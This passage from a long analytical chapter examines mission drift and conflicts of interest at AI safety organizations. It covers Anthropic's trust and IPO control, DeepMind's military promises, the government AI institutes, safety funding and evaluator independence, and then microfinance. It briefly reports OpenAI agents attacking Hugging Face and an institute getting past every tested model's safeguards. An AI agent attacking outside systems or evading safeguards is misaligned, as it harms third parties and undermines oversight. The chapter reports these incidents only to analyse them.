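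Anthropic's board appointed the first five trustees, who then chose their own successors for one-year terms. Two had left and had not been replaced by the time the chapter appeared. Short terms make it harder for trustees to grow too loyal to managers, but give them little time to learn the business and act like owners. In 2026, Anthropic announced Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, as a new trustee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

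The trustees' main power is indirect. Anthropic must consult them before it changes its safety policy, but the board makes the decision, so trustees who object strongly would have to replace directors. If the trustees fail to act, the company and its larger stockholders may sue them, but the public, whom the trust is meant to serve, has no clear right to sue.

### What the filing gave the founders

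On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares on the Nasdaq exchange. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing created five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public. The trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares, would continue to elect a majority of the board. On almost all other matters, a single share would carry 50.1% of the vote.

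A company called Founder LLC holds that share. Its seven members include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Ben Mann is not a member, though Anthropic says it is still fair to call him a cofounder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). The founders lose control if fewer than three of them remain in the group for 90 days.

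This protects the company well against the takeovers that Hart and Zingales describe, because a bidder who bought every public share would still have a minority of the votes. The founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and can do so without losing control. If a safety delay cut the share price by 10%, a founder with $10 billion in shares would lose $1 billion, but only $200 million if she had already given away 80% of them. She might still care about the charities that received the shares she gave away, especially if they kept them.

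But the founders' votes protect the purpose only as the founders understand it. As chief executive, Amodei was one of the two officials responsible for proposing changes to the safety policy, including the 2026 rewrite. If the founders come to believe that another commitment no longer makes sense, public shareholders cannot stop them from dropping it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) argues that the structure could shield long-term research from demands for quick returns, but that it leaves a small group to make judgments about safety that may shape Claude for years.

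The trust is supposed to check the founders, and its power has no end date, but shareholders can amend it. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. An alliance of executives and staff also defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, but OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave, while Anthropic's could use their votes. Employees who hold valuable shares have a financial reason to side with the founders if the trustees try to slow the company down, though they could also restrain the founders by refusing to side with them. The trust should become more powerful once enough founders have left, since nobody will then hold the special share's 50.1%.

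### Money and the cost of a pause

Investors accepted these terms. The offering in November raised about $81 billion, the most ever, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI's investors had made some of their money conditional on a more conventional structure. The offering suggests that a company can raise enormous sums while a trust chooses most of its directors. But unlike OpenAI, Anthropic never limited its investors' profits, and investors may have accepted the trust because they did not expect it to cost them much.

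*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that two of Anthropic's suppliers bought its shares. Google bought about $10 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. Broadcom supplies computing equipment to Anthropic and has offered to help finance the payments for it. Google and Broadcom are superstakeholders because they are both shareholders and suppliers.

Anthropic has also made large spending commitments. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in the October filing, while Mowshowitz put all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that an updated filing on 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in total spending commitments. That equals about thirteen years of revenue at the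 third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter, so the company is relying on rapid growth to pay for them.

If Anthropic paused training, it could still sell its existing models and use much of the leased equipment to run them, but it would soon lose customers to rivals' newer models. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models can speed up the development of their successors. In 2023 the company had listed this kind of ability among the likely signs of a level 4 model. The first policy allowed such models if they were made safe, so planning to build them does not contradict it. But the business now depends on reaching a capability that, under that policy, was a reason to stop until the safeguards were ready.

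## DeepMind, Safe Superintelligence and government AI safety institutes: shorter case reports

Anthropic's founders kept enough votes to stop outsiders from taking over the company. Other organizations with similar worries about AI have answered to a parent company, government ministers, investors or donors. Short accounts of them can show that an outcome is possible, such as a buyer undoing a promise it made when it bought an organization, but not how often it happens.

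Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and found that competition had weakened ethics oversight at all four. But Frimpong chose companies partly because they had documented controversies over ethics or governance, so finding this at all four is not surprising. Frimpong explicitly does not claim that the results generalize statistically.

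### DeepMind and its buyer

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. They worried about it from early on, and in 2011 Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. Google bought the company in 2014. DeepMind could have stayed independent, but Google offered computing power and money, according to 9to5Google's summary of a profile in The Economist's magazine 1843. Before the sale, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. Under the agreement, an ethics board would have sole control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created.

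The founders also obtained a promise about military use. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis has said the acquisition agreement ruled out using DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes". TIME describes the promise slightly differently, as covering military and surveillance uses. Outsiders know the terms mainly from people involved in the deal. Even Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to CFR, the think tank where Mallaby works.

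The promise was hard to enforce because Google had made it to people who became its employees after the sale. They could argue or resign, but no outsider is publicly known to have had the power to sue Google over it. The ethics board met only once, according to TIME, and Google soon replaced it with company-wide AI principles.

DeepMind's managers spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. Google ended the talks in spring 2021, as The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* reports. The founders had suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control such powerful AI, according to The Verge Today. But Google was covering DeepMind's large losses, so the founders had little bargaining power. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team. Alba and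 Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, describe the merger as an attempt to keep up in the AI race.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google adopted its AI principles in response to staff protests. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyze drone footage for the US military, and dozens resigned the next month. In June Google published the principles, which set limits on its work with weapons and surveillance (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*).

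Google's *AI Principles* set narrower limits than DeepMind's promise. The company said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons, or for anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others to do so. It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but it did not rule out military customers. A general-purpose model that helps an army choose targets might fall outside the weapons clause, because injuring people is not the model's principal purpose. Google also warned that the list might "evolve".

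By 2024, according to TIME, Google was selling DeepMind's technology to militaries, including Israel's Ministry of Defense, as part of its cloud services. In May of that year, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, signed a letter asking managers to end military access and create a new body to prevent it. Google replied that its contract with Israel was not aimed at military work "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, told staff that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the employees' requests. Several employees also said that, for privacy reasons, Google could see little of how governments used its services, so it might be unable to check whether they were following its terms.

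In February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue, including the wording on weapons and surveillance (Fortune, 2025). Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika explained the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, that governments and standards bodies now published their own frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition. They concluded that companies and governments that shared democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

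This is a reasonable case for working with some armed forces but a poor one for dropping the whole list, because Google could have kept its ban on surveillance that broke international norms and still helped democracies defend themselves. Google retained softer commitments to keep its work consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to require that benefits substantially outweigh risks. In the same post, it announced a stricter version of its safety framework, with new measures against theft of its models and AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. Google therefore loosened its limits on customers while adding precautions against accidents and misuse. A year later, Google (2026) described the revised principles as reflecting its "latest understanding of the opportunities and risks".

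### The Pentagon contract

On 27 April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use its AI for classified work, over protests from its researchers. The contract gave the department direct access to Google's models through software, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). It covered "any lawful purpose" (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026), and Anthropic had refused similar terms.

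Turner had tried to prevent this with a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight mechanisms that would have limited autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but they never replied. Turner left in June. DeepMind's British employees had already begun campaigning for a union, and in October the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries (Biddle (2026) interviewed her in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The contract's reported terms are better evidence of a broken promise than the resignations, which show how strongly some employees objected.

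Hassabis once wanted safety guarantees that would not depend on trusting anyone. He later told his biographer that he had decided to build real trust instead, so that he would be "at the table" when safety questions came up. Turner argues that if this influence were worth much, it should have produced at least one binding limit in the Pentagon contract. This is a fair test of Hassabis's influence over military use, but a weaker test of his influence elsewhere. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, which outsiders would not see. Turner is also guessing when he writes that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, never threatened to leave over the contract.

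In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Dean left to start a Google-backed company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Neither move is known to be connected to the Pentagon. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) points to competition instead, since Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late and several leading researchers had joined rivals.

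According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Hassabis has also called for a US standards body to govern every company at the frontier, modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. He would have less reason to ask for rules that bind everyone if he were using competition only as an excuse.

"Drift" fairly describes what happened to DeepMind's promise on military use. The promise was specific, Google made it before it knew what it would give up by keeping it, and DeepMind's technology was reaching military customers before Google rewrote its principles. The fate of the ethics board is harder to judge, because its main power concerned a technology DeepMind had not yet built.

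### The British and American institutes

Governments can change an organization's purpose more openly than a parent company can. In November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit in England, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute to test advanced models and study their dangers. No law established either institute, so the government could change its remit without asking the legislature. The American nuclear regulator, by contrast, rewrote its mission statement because an act of Congress required it to.

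Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on free speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said its work would not change. On the same day, he announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. His department was therefore promoting the industry while its institute tested the industry's models, which is close to a dual mandate.

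The institute's later work mostly supports Kyle. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, which doesn't fit easily into a narrow idea of security. It also continued to study how AI affects people's political opinions. In December 2025 it published a report on two years of tests on more than thirty models, and said it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. This finding was awkward for companies whose cooperation it needed. The institute still had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its remit narrowed with the change of name, especially on bias, but its work on the most severe risks changed little in the first year.

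The American institute changed more. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, and Congress had allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center would still test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it would also examine foreign AI systems and promote the American industry by opposing foreign regulations that burdened its companies.

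Its published work partly reflects this. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. In September 2025 the center published a long comparison of American models with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and found DeepSeek's less capable and less secure. The finding may well be right, but it also helped American companies sell their products. The center was still examining American systems, and that same month OpenAI credited it with finding security flaws in an OpenAI agent. A good test of the center's independence would be whether it publishes unfavorable results about American models as readily as about Chinese ones.

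An elected government replaced the center's purpose in a public statement, so calling this drift would wrongly blame the staff for gradually losing sight of it. The case still shows that the original purpose had little protection. A minister could add promotion to a safety body's duties without a vote or an official inquiry.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that the company would do nothing else until then. They expected this to protect safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure.

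Safe Superintelligence had no product to sell when it raised $1 billion in September 2024 and about $2 billion more the next spring, at a valuation of $32 billion. Its investors included Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia, and Google also supplied it with computing power. The company had no customers to influence it, but its investors and suppliers still could.

Safe Superintelligence also faced pressure from rivals. In mid-2025 Meta tried to buy the company, according to press reports. Sutskever kept it independent, but Gross left for Meta, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. The company still had no product at the end of 2025, so it had kept the part of its promise that is easiest to check. Doing so had not been hard so far, because investors were still supplying the money that other developers have to earn.

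In November 2025 Sutskever gave two reasons why Safe Superintelligence might change its plan. Superintelligence might take a long time to build, and the world might benefit from seeing powerful AI at work before then. The second is a serious safety argument, because people may prepare better for something they can observe, but both reasons would also justify selling products.

Safe Superintelligence has published very little about its research, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it concerns safety. A company that stays out of the market avoids some commercial temptations, but it also gives critics less to examine, because outsiders can test models that are sold.

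### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two donors founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to hasten the arrival of AI smarter than people. That was almost the opposite of its present purpose. Yudkowsky soon concluded that such an AI would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to research on how to make one safe. It also inadvertently helped the field advance when DeepMind's founders met the investor Peter Thiel at its 2010 conference. Thiel became one of their first backers.

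By the end of 2020 the institute's leaders judged that their main research program had largely failed. In January 2024 they announced that they would prioritize influencing policy and public opinion, because they thought safety research was very unlikely to succeed in time. They wanted governments to agree on an international halt to the development of smarter-than-human AI. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, made this case to a wide audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

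Since its early reversal, the institute has changed its methods but kept its aim of preventing a catastrophe. An organization seeking growth would not obviously have chosen to campaign for a halt, because that meant opposing the companies that employ most of the field's researchers and have made many potential donors rich. But the institute had given up on its research and could have closed instead. The campaign gave it a reason to continue, much as work on birth defects did for the American polio charity.

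The institute's finances made the change easier. Large cryptocurrency donations in 2021 had given it several years of reserves, and it did not hold another public fundraiser until late 2025. The donors had already given the money, so they could not make it conditional on what the institute said next.

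## Staff, pay and funding in AI safety: counts, surveys and disclosures

AI companies can weaken watchdog organizations by hiring away their staff, and donors can weaken them by withholding money. Single cases, such as the 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI, show how much power skilled employees have. Figures from many organizations can show how widespread these pressures are, but not whether they change anyone's conduct. A researcher who takes money from an AI company, or later works for one, may have held the same views anyway.

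### Movement between organizations

No public count fully tracks how safety staff move between companies, evaluators and governments, and the partial counts measure different things. MATS, a selective training program, takes about 100 scholars a year. Over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security, according to a MATS figure cited in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*. That share includes people at AI companies, so it doesn't measure how many alumni work outside the industry.

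Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety there had fallen from about 30 to 16. The venture capital firm SignalFire calculated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. Some may have wanted to work for a more careful company, but Anthropic was also hiring quickly and its shares were rising. SignalFire counted engineers of all kinds, so its figure is weak evidence about safety staff in particular.

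Grantmakers have also taken jobs at AI companies and the OpenAI Foundation. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and by February 2025 had joined Anthropic, where his wife is president, according to Fortune (2025). The OpenAI Foundation has since hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient and Michael Belinsky, who ran the AI safety program at the foundation Schmidt Sciences. These moves show how small the field is. Testing whether grantmakers favor future employers would require comparing the grants made by those who left with the grants made by colleagues who stayed.

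### What nonprofits can pay

In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers are rare, but ordinary company pay also includes shares, which nonprofits don't have. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists engineering jobs at a grantmaking organization paying $250,000 to $350,000, and fellowships at Schmidt Sciences paying $160,000.

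Government pay is further behind. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, and the main US civil service pay scale tops out just below $200,000. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in an interview that government institutes had struggled to keep staff (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

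METR's founder, posting on a forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that hiring was the main limit on how much research METR could publish. She added that fundraising partly limited hiring because company pay was rising so fast. This is direct testimony that competition for talent reduces outside scrutiny, although it comes from a fundraising appeal.

Competition may also make the scrutiny milder. If evaluators soften their reports because they hope for company jobs, those who later join a company should have written milder reports beforehand than those who never do, but nobody appears to have checked this.

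### The "right to warn" letter

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people who worked or had worked at Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI. All four signatories still at OpenAI withheld their names. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them. Whistleblower laws were little help, because they mainly protect people who report crimes, and many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal.

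The letter asked companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. It also asked them not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed.

The letter's thirteen signers chose to take part, so they cannot be treated as representative of the thousands who did not sign. But OpenAI's documents supported part of their complaint. A few weeks before the letter, journalists had revealed that the company's exit papers threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticize it. Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had refused to make that promise even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing. OpenAI dropped the policy after the reports. The exit papers show how pay can be used to buy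 silence, without any need to guess at motives. A 2025 California law now protects safety staff at large AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

### Should careful people work at frontier companies?

People who favor joining AI companies argue that if careful researchers stay away, less careful ones will take the jobs. The companies make the same argument for staying at the frontier. Opponents reply that safety staff also make the products easier to sell and lend the company their reputations. Many safety staff own shares that would lose value if they recommended a delay.

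Some critics want safety staff to refuse shares or accept lower pay. Others object that this would push people who care about both safety and money into jobs making models more powerful. Companies could avoid that problem by paying safety staff the same amount in cash.

Much of the dispute depends on how easily a company could replace a researcher. Someone easily replaced adds little influence by joining, but also does little harm. The number of safety researchers a company employs does not measure their influence. Outsiders could judge it better if companies recorded when safety staff recommended a delay and what managers then did.

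### Who pays for AI safety work

Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, has estimated how much the main funders give. Many of the figures are guesses, some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and Coefficient's figure for 2026 also covers other catastrophic risks.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
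| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

Coefficient supplied about 72% of the listed funding in 2025. In 2026, about 13% should come from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is almost entirely OpenAI shares. By November, the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants.

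The share is much larger if it includes donors who have invested in AI companies. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* reports that he invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds, and that the couple moved $500 million of the stake into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who led one of those rounds, pay for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main grants. Together, Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the OpenAI Foundation account for about 71% of the money expected for 2026.

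That percentage measures possible conflicts of interest, not the industry's influence. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and Tallinn at Skype. Tallinn also wants to fund work on speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches, some of which could lower the value of AI shares.

In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because of the researcher's public statements, which it called "objectionable" and "disturbing". The fund's stated reasons were unrelated to protecting an AI company, but other grantees will have noticed that public statements can cost them funding.

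Some funders have rules against conflicts of interest. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. By default, Coefficient and its partner foundation, Good Ventures, donate any shares they acquire in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation so that they do not profit from the policies they fund. As Manifund describes it, the rule covers the foundations' investments but not their donors' personal shares.

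Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe projects that the founders and employees of Anthropic, together with the OpenAI Foundation, may eventually have about $370 billion from AI shares to give away. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that budgets for checking AI companies would then shrink whenever those companies' shares fell.

AI safety lost a large donor in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder funded work in the field, collapsed. Its administrators sold its Anthropic stake for $884 million to repay customers and clawed back some of the grants its charitable fund had made. A donor quoted in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* argues that money from legitimately earned Anthropic shares would be safe from such claims. That would protect grants a charity has already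 received, but the charity could still lose future funding.

### How evaluators depend on companies

METR and Apollo Research, which both test AI models, have opposite rules on payment. METR has accepted no money from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of frontier companies. An undated forum post by its founder describes what seems to be an earlier, looser rule, under which METR would consider gifts from junior company staff if those gifts made up less than half of its funding. If that rule did come first, METR became stricter as AI employees grew richer, which is the opposite of what one would expect from mission drift.

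METR still uses large amounts of free access to AI companies' models. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains how needing that access affected METR's work with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Until a company approved the release of its private information, it could withdraw without the public learning of it. Each company could also have information about itself removed, and METR mentioned the removals only if it thought they mattered a great deal to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

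Such an admission of influence is rarer and more useful than a record of who depends on whom. The influence had limits, since the companies could not veto the report, though some had that power under earlier agreements, and METR stands by its conclusions. Its later criticism of Anthropic's monitoring also suggests that METR will publish bad news about a company whose cooperation it needs.

Apollo Research charges companies the market rate for evaluations. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from companies that Apollo evaluates. It also bars staff from evaluating a company in which they have a financial interest. These rules remove any direct reward for a favorable report, but Apollo still has a reason to keep its customers happy enough to hire it again.

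Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation. It had raised money from investors and was building products to monitor AI agents, which it would sell first to companies at the frontier of developing or using them. It may therefore end up evaluating the same companies that buy its software. One of its three directors, and later two of six, will hold a "mission seat" that allows them to put the mission first. Kokotajlo is the first to hold one. Because these directors are a minority of the board, they can object to a decision but cannot block it by votes alone. Apollo had said since 2023 that it might make this change, so the new legal form is not evidence of drift. A better test will be whether its reports on its software customers become milder than those on other companies.

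OpenAI also chose who would investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to TNW, two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Redwood had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient the previous November, so it needed access from OpenAI but not money.

### Epoch AI, FrontierMath and Mechanize

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, announced FrontierMath, a set of hard, unpublished mathematics problems for testing AI models. The next month, OpenAI revealed that its o3 model had scored a little over 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had paid for the problems. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized after an Epoch contractor complained that contributing mathematicians had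 not known about the funding.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch's contract with OpenAI, which funded the work, barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without its permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before OpenAI unveiled o3. The contract did allow Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but Epoch failed to tell many of them.

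OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was still preparing to hold back. That made OpenAI's score for o3 harder to trust, though it does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%. The model and the problems differed slightly from those in OpenAI's test, but Epoch did publish a score that embarrassed its customer.

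Epoch has since promised to disclose such arrangements from the start. Its *Funders* page lists paid and joint work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not the amounts. Epoch says most of its money comes from grants and donations. Of the roughly $50 million in donations for which it gives figures, about 96% came from Coefficient. If resource dependence theory is right, Coefficient should have more influence over Epoch than OpenAI does.

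In April 2025 Besiroglu and two colleagues from Epoch founded Mechanize, which makes simulated workplaces and training data for AI. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that its aim is the "full automation of all work". Critics were dismayed that people safety donors had supported would now speed up AI.

Mechanize is a weak example of a safety organization drifting, because its founders left Epoch to start it and Epoch itself did not become an automation company. Epoch also describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good, and invests some of its own funds in AI and chip companies. Donors who gave to Epoch to reduce the dangers of AI were funding knowledge and skills that anyone could use.

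### Which risks get studied

Companies could also shape the field by choosing what their researchers study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025, and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. With credit divided among co-authors, this research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'.

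The companies concentrated on adjusting and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for terms related to risks in use, such as medical applications, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. They blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that prioritizes unlikely catastrophes, but they test neither explanation.

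The counts give some support to the commercial explanation. Companies wrote about 30% of all papers, but only about one in seven of those on misinformation or medicine. They wrote 46% of the papers on accuracy, which covers made-up facts and coding errors. Customers notice such errors, so a company has a commercial reason to fix them.

But universities, which had no chatbot to sell, largely neglected the same risks. Keyword searches also miss papers that use other words, and companies may study their products without publishing the results. Google wrote almost two-thirds of the company papers and Anthropic about 4%, so the totals are weak evidence about companies founded in the name of safety. A company whose founders worried about losing control of AI has not drifted from its mission by studying how to control it, even if the company neglects other harms.

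### Too few cases for a pattern

Some defenders of safety start-ups object that critics keep citing the same few examples, mainly OpenAI and Anthropic, which are too few to show that safety organizations tend to turn harmful. Both companies also build frontier models, which most safety organizations do not, so their problems may come from that business.

The objection is right that a few examples can't show how common drift is. If a researcher picked five safety organizations at random and found that two had drifted, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 5% to 85%. The real examples are even weaker evidence, because critics chose them for being famous.

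A small sample does not show that drift is rare, either, and a larger one is available. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants to 114 organizations in its main round alone. Researchers could record what each one promised, then check in five years what it does, who funds it and where its staff have gone, including those that have closed.

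## Microfinance lenders, hospitals and other organizations studied in large numbers

Researchers have not yet followed enough safety organizations to say how often they drift. The best available substitute is the rate of drift in two other kinds of organization with a social mission, microfinance lenders and American hospitals. Hundreds or thousands of each pursue roughly the same purpose and report comparable figures, and some have changed their legal form while similar ones have not. However, lenders and hospitals fail in very different ways from a nuclear inspectorate.

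### Compartamos

The most disputed case in microfinance is Banco Compartamos, a Mexican lender that started as a charity. In April 2007 its owners sold 30% of their holdings on the stock market. *Microfinance Meets the Market* (Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, 2009) reports that investors wanted thirteen times as many shares as were for sale, and that the bank was soon worth $1.6 billion. Its customers, mostly poor women with tiny businesses, were paying 94% a year in interest and tax. In 2005 almost a quarter of the bank's interest income was profit.

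Yunus said he was shocked and compared Compartamos to the moneylenders that microfinance was supposed to replace. The bank's supporters answered that profits had paid for its growth from 60,000 customers in 2000 to more than 800,000 in 2007, and that most of those customers would otherwise have had worse options. Cull and colleagues think the bank could have charged much less and still grown, though more slowly. They add that the typical informal loan comes from a relative or neighbor and carries no interest, so comparing the bank's rates only with a moneylender's makes them look better.

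The two sides disagree about whether the mission was to reach as many poor people as possible or to leave each borrower with as much of her income as possible, but they hardly disagree about the facts. Compartamos was also unusually profitable. In 2004 its profit was more than 50% of its owners' capital, compared with 10% at the median microfinance bank and 3% at the median nonprofit lender.

### Loan sizes at 379 lenders

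In *Microfinance mission drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) looked for drift across the industry. They used rating agencies' data on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008. Their main measure was average loan size, since poorer people usually borrow less.

The average loan size did not rise over the period, even though average income per person in developing countries almost doubled. Lending to groups and in villages, two other signs of reaching the poor, became more common. However, fewer lenders reported a preference for women, which points in the other direction.

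Mersland and Strøm also explained when an individual lender would drift. If deposits and the risk of default are left out, their model reduces to

average loan = (profit per client + running costs per client) / margin per dollar lent

Suppose a lender keeps 20 cents a year on each dollar it lends, after paying for its funds. If each client costs $50 to serve and the lender wants $10 of profit from her, the average loan has to be $300. If the owners start to demand $20, the average loan has to be $350, and the lender will look for richer customers. But if the lender also cuts its costs to $40 per client, $300 is enough again.

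The data fitted this model. Loans were larger where profit or costs per client were higher, and costs had about one and a half times as much influence as profit. An inefficient charity could therefore drift further from the poor than an efficient business. The direction of influence is uncertain, because larger loans also bring in more profit and take more work. Mersland and Strøm partly addressed this by using figures from earlier years, but a long-standing plan to find richer customers could raise both last year's profits and the size of this year's loans.

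The finding of "no general rise" is also weaker evidence against drift than it may seem. If half the lenders had increased their loans by 30% and the other half had cut theirs by 30%, the average would have stayed about the same even though half the industry had drifted. The agencies usually obtained only about four years of figures for each lender, which is a short time for detecting gradual change. Lenders also volunteered for rating, mainly to attract outside funding, and those with smaller loans may have joined the sample later.

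Growth can also hide drift. CGAP's *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?* explains that lenders limit their risk by keeping a client's first few loans small, even if she could afford to repay more. The number of borrowers in Mersland and Strøm's sample was growing by 44% a year, so many of them were probably on small early loans. That would hold down the average loan size even if new clients were richer than earlier ones. Mersland and Strøm suggest looking at the average loan to new clients.

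*Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009) reached a different result. Using 2007 data on 600 lenders in 84 countries, it found signs of drift among those that were commercializing rapidly, whose average loans grew as their mix of clients changed. Both findings can be true, because a minority of fast-changing lenders can drift without moving the industry average.

### One lender, five verdicts

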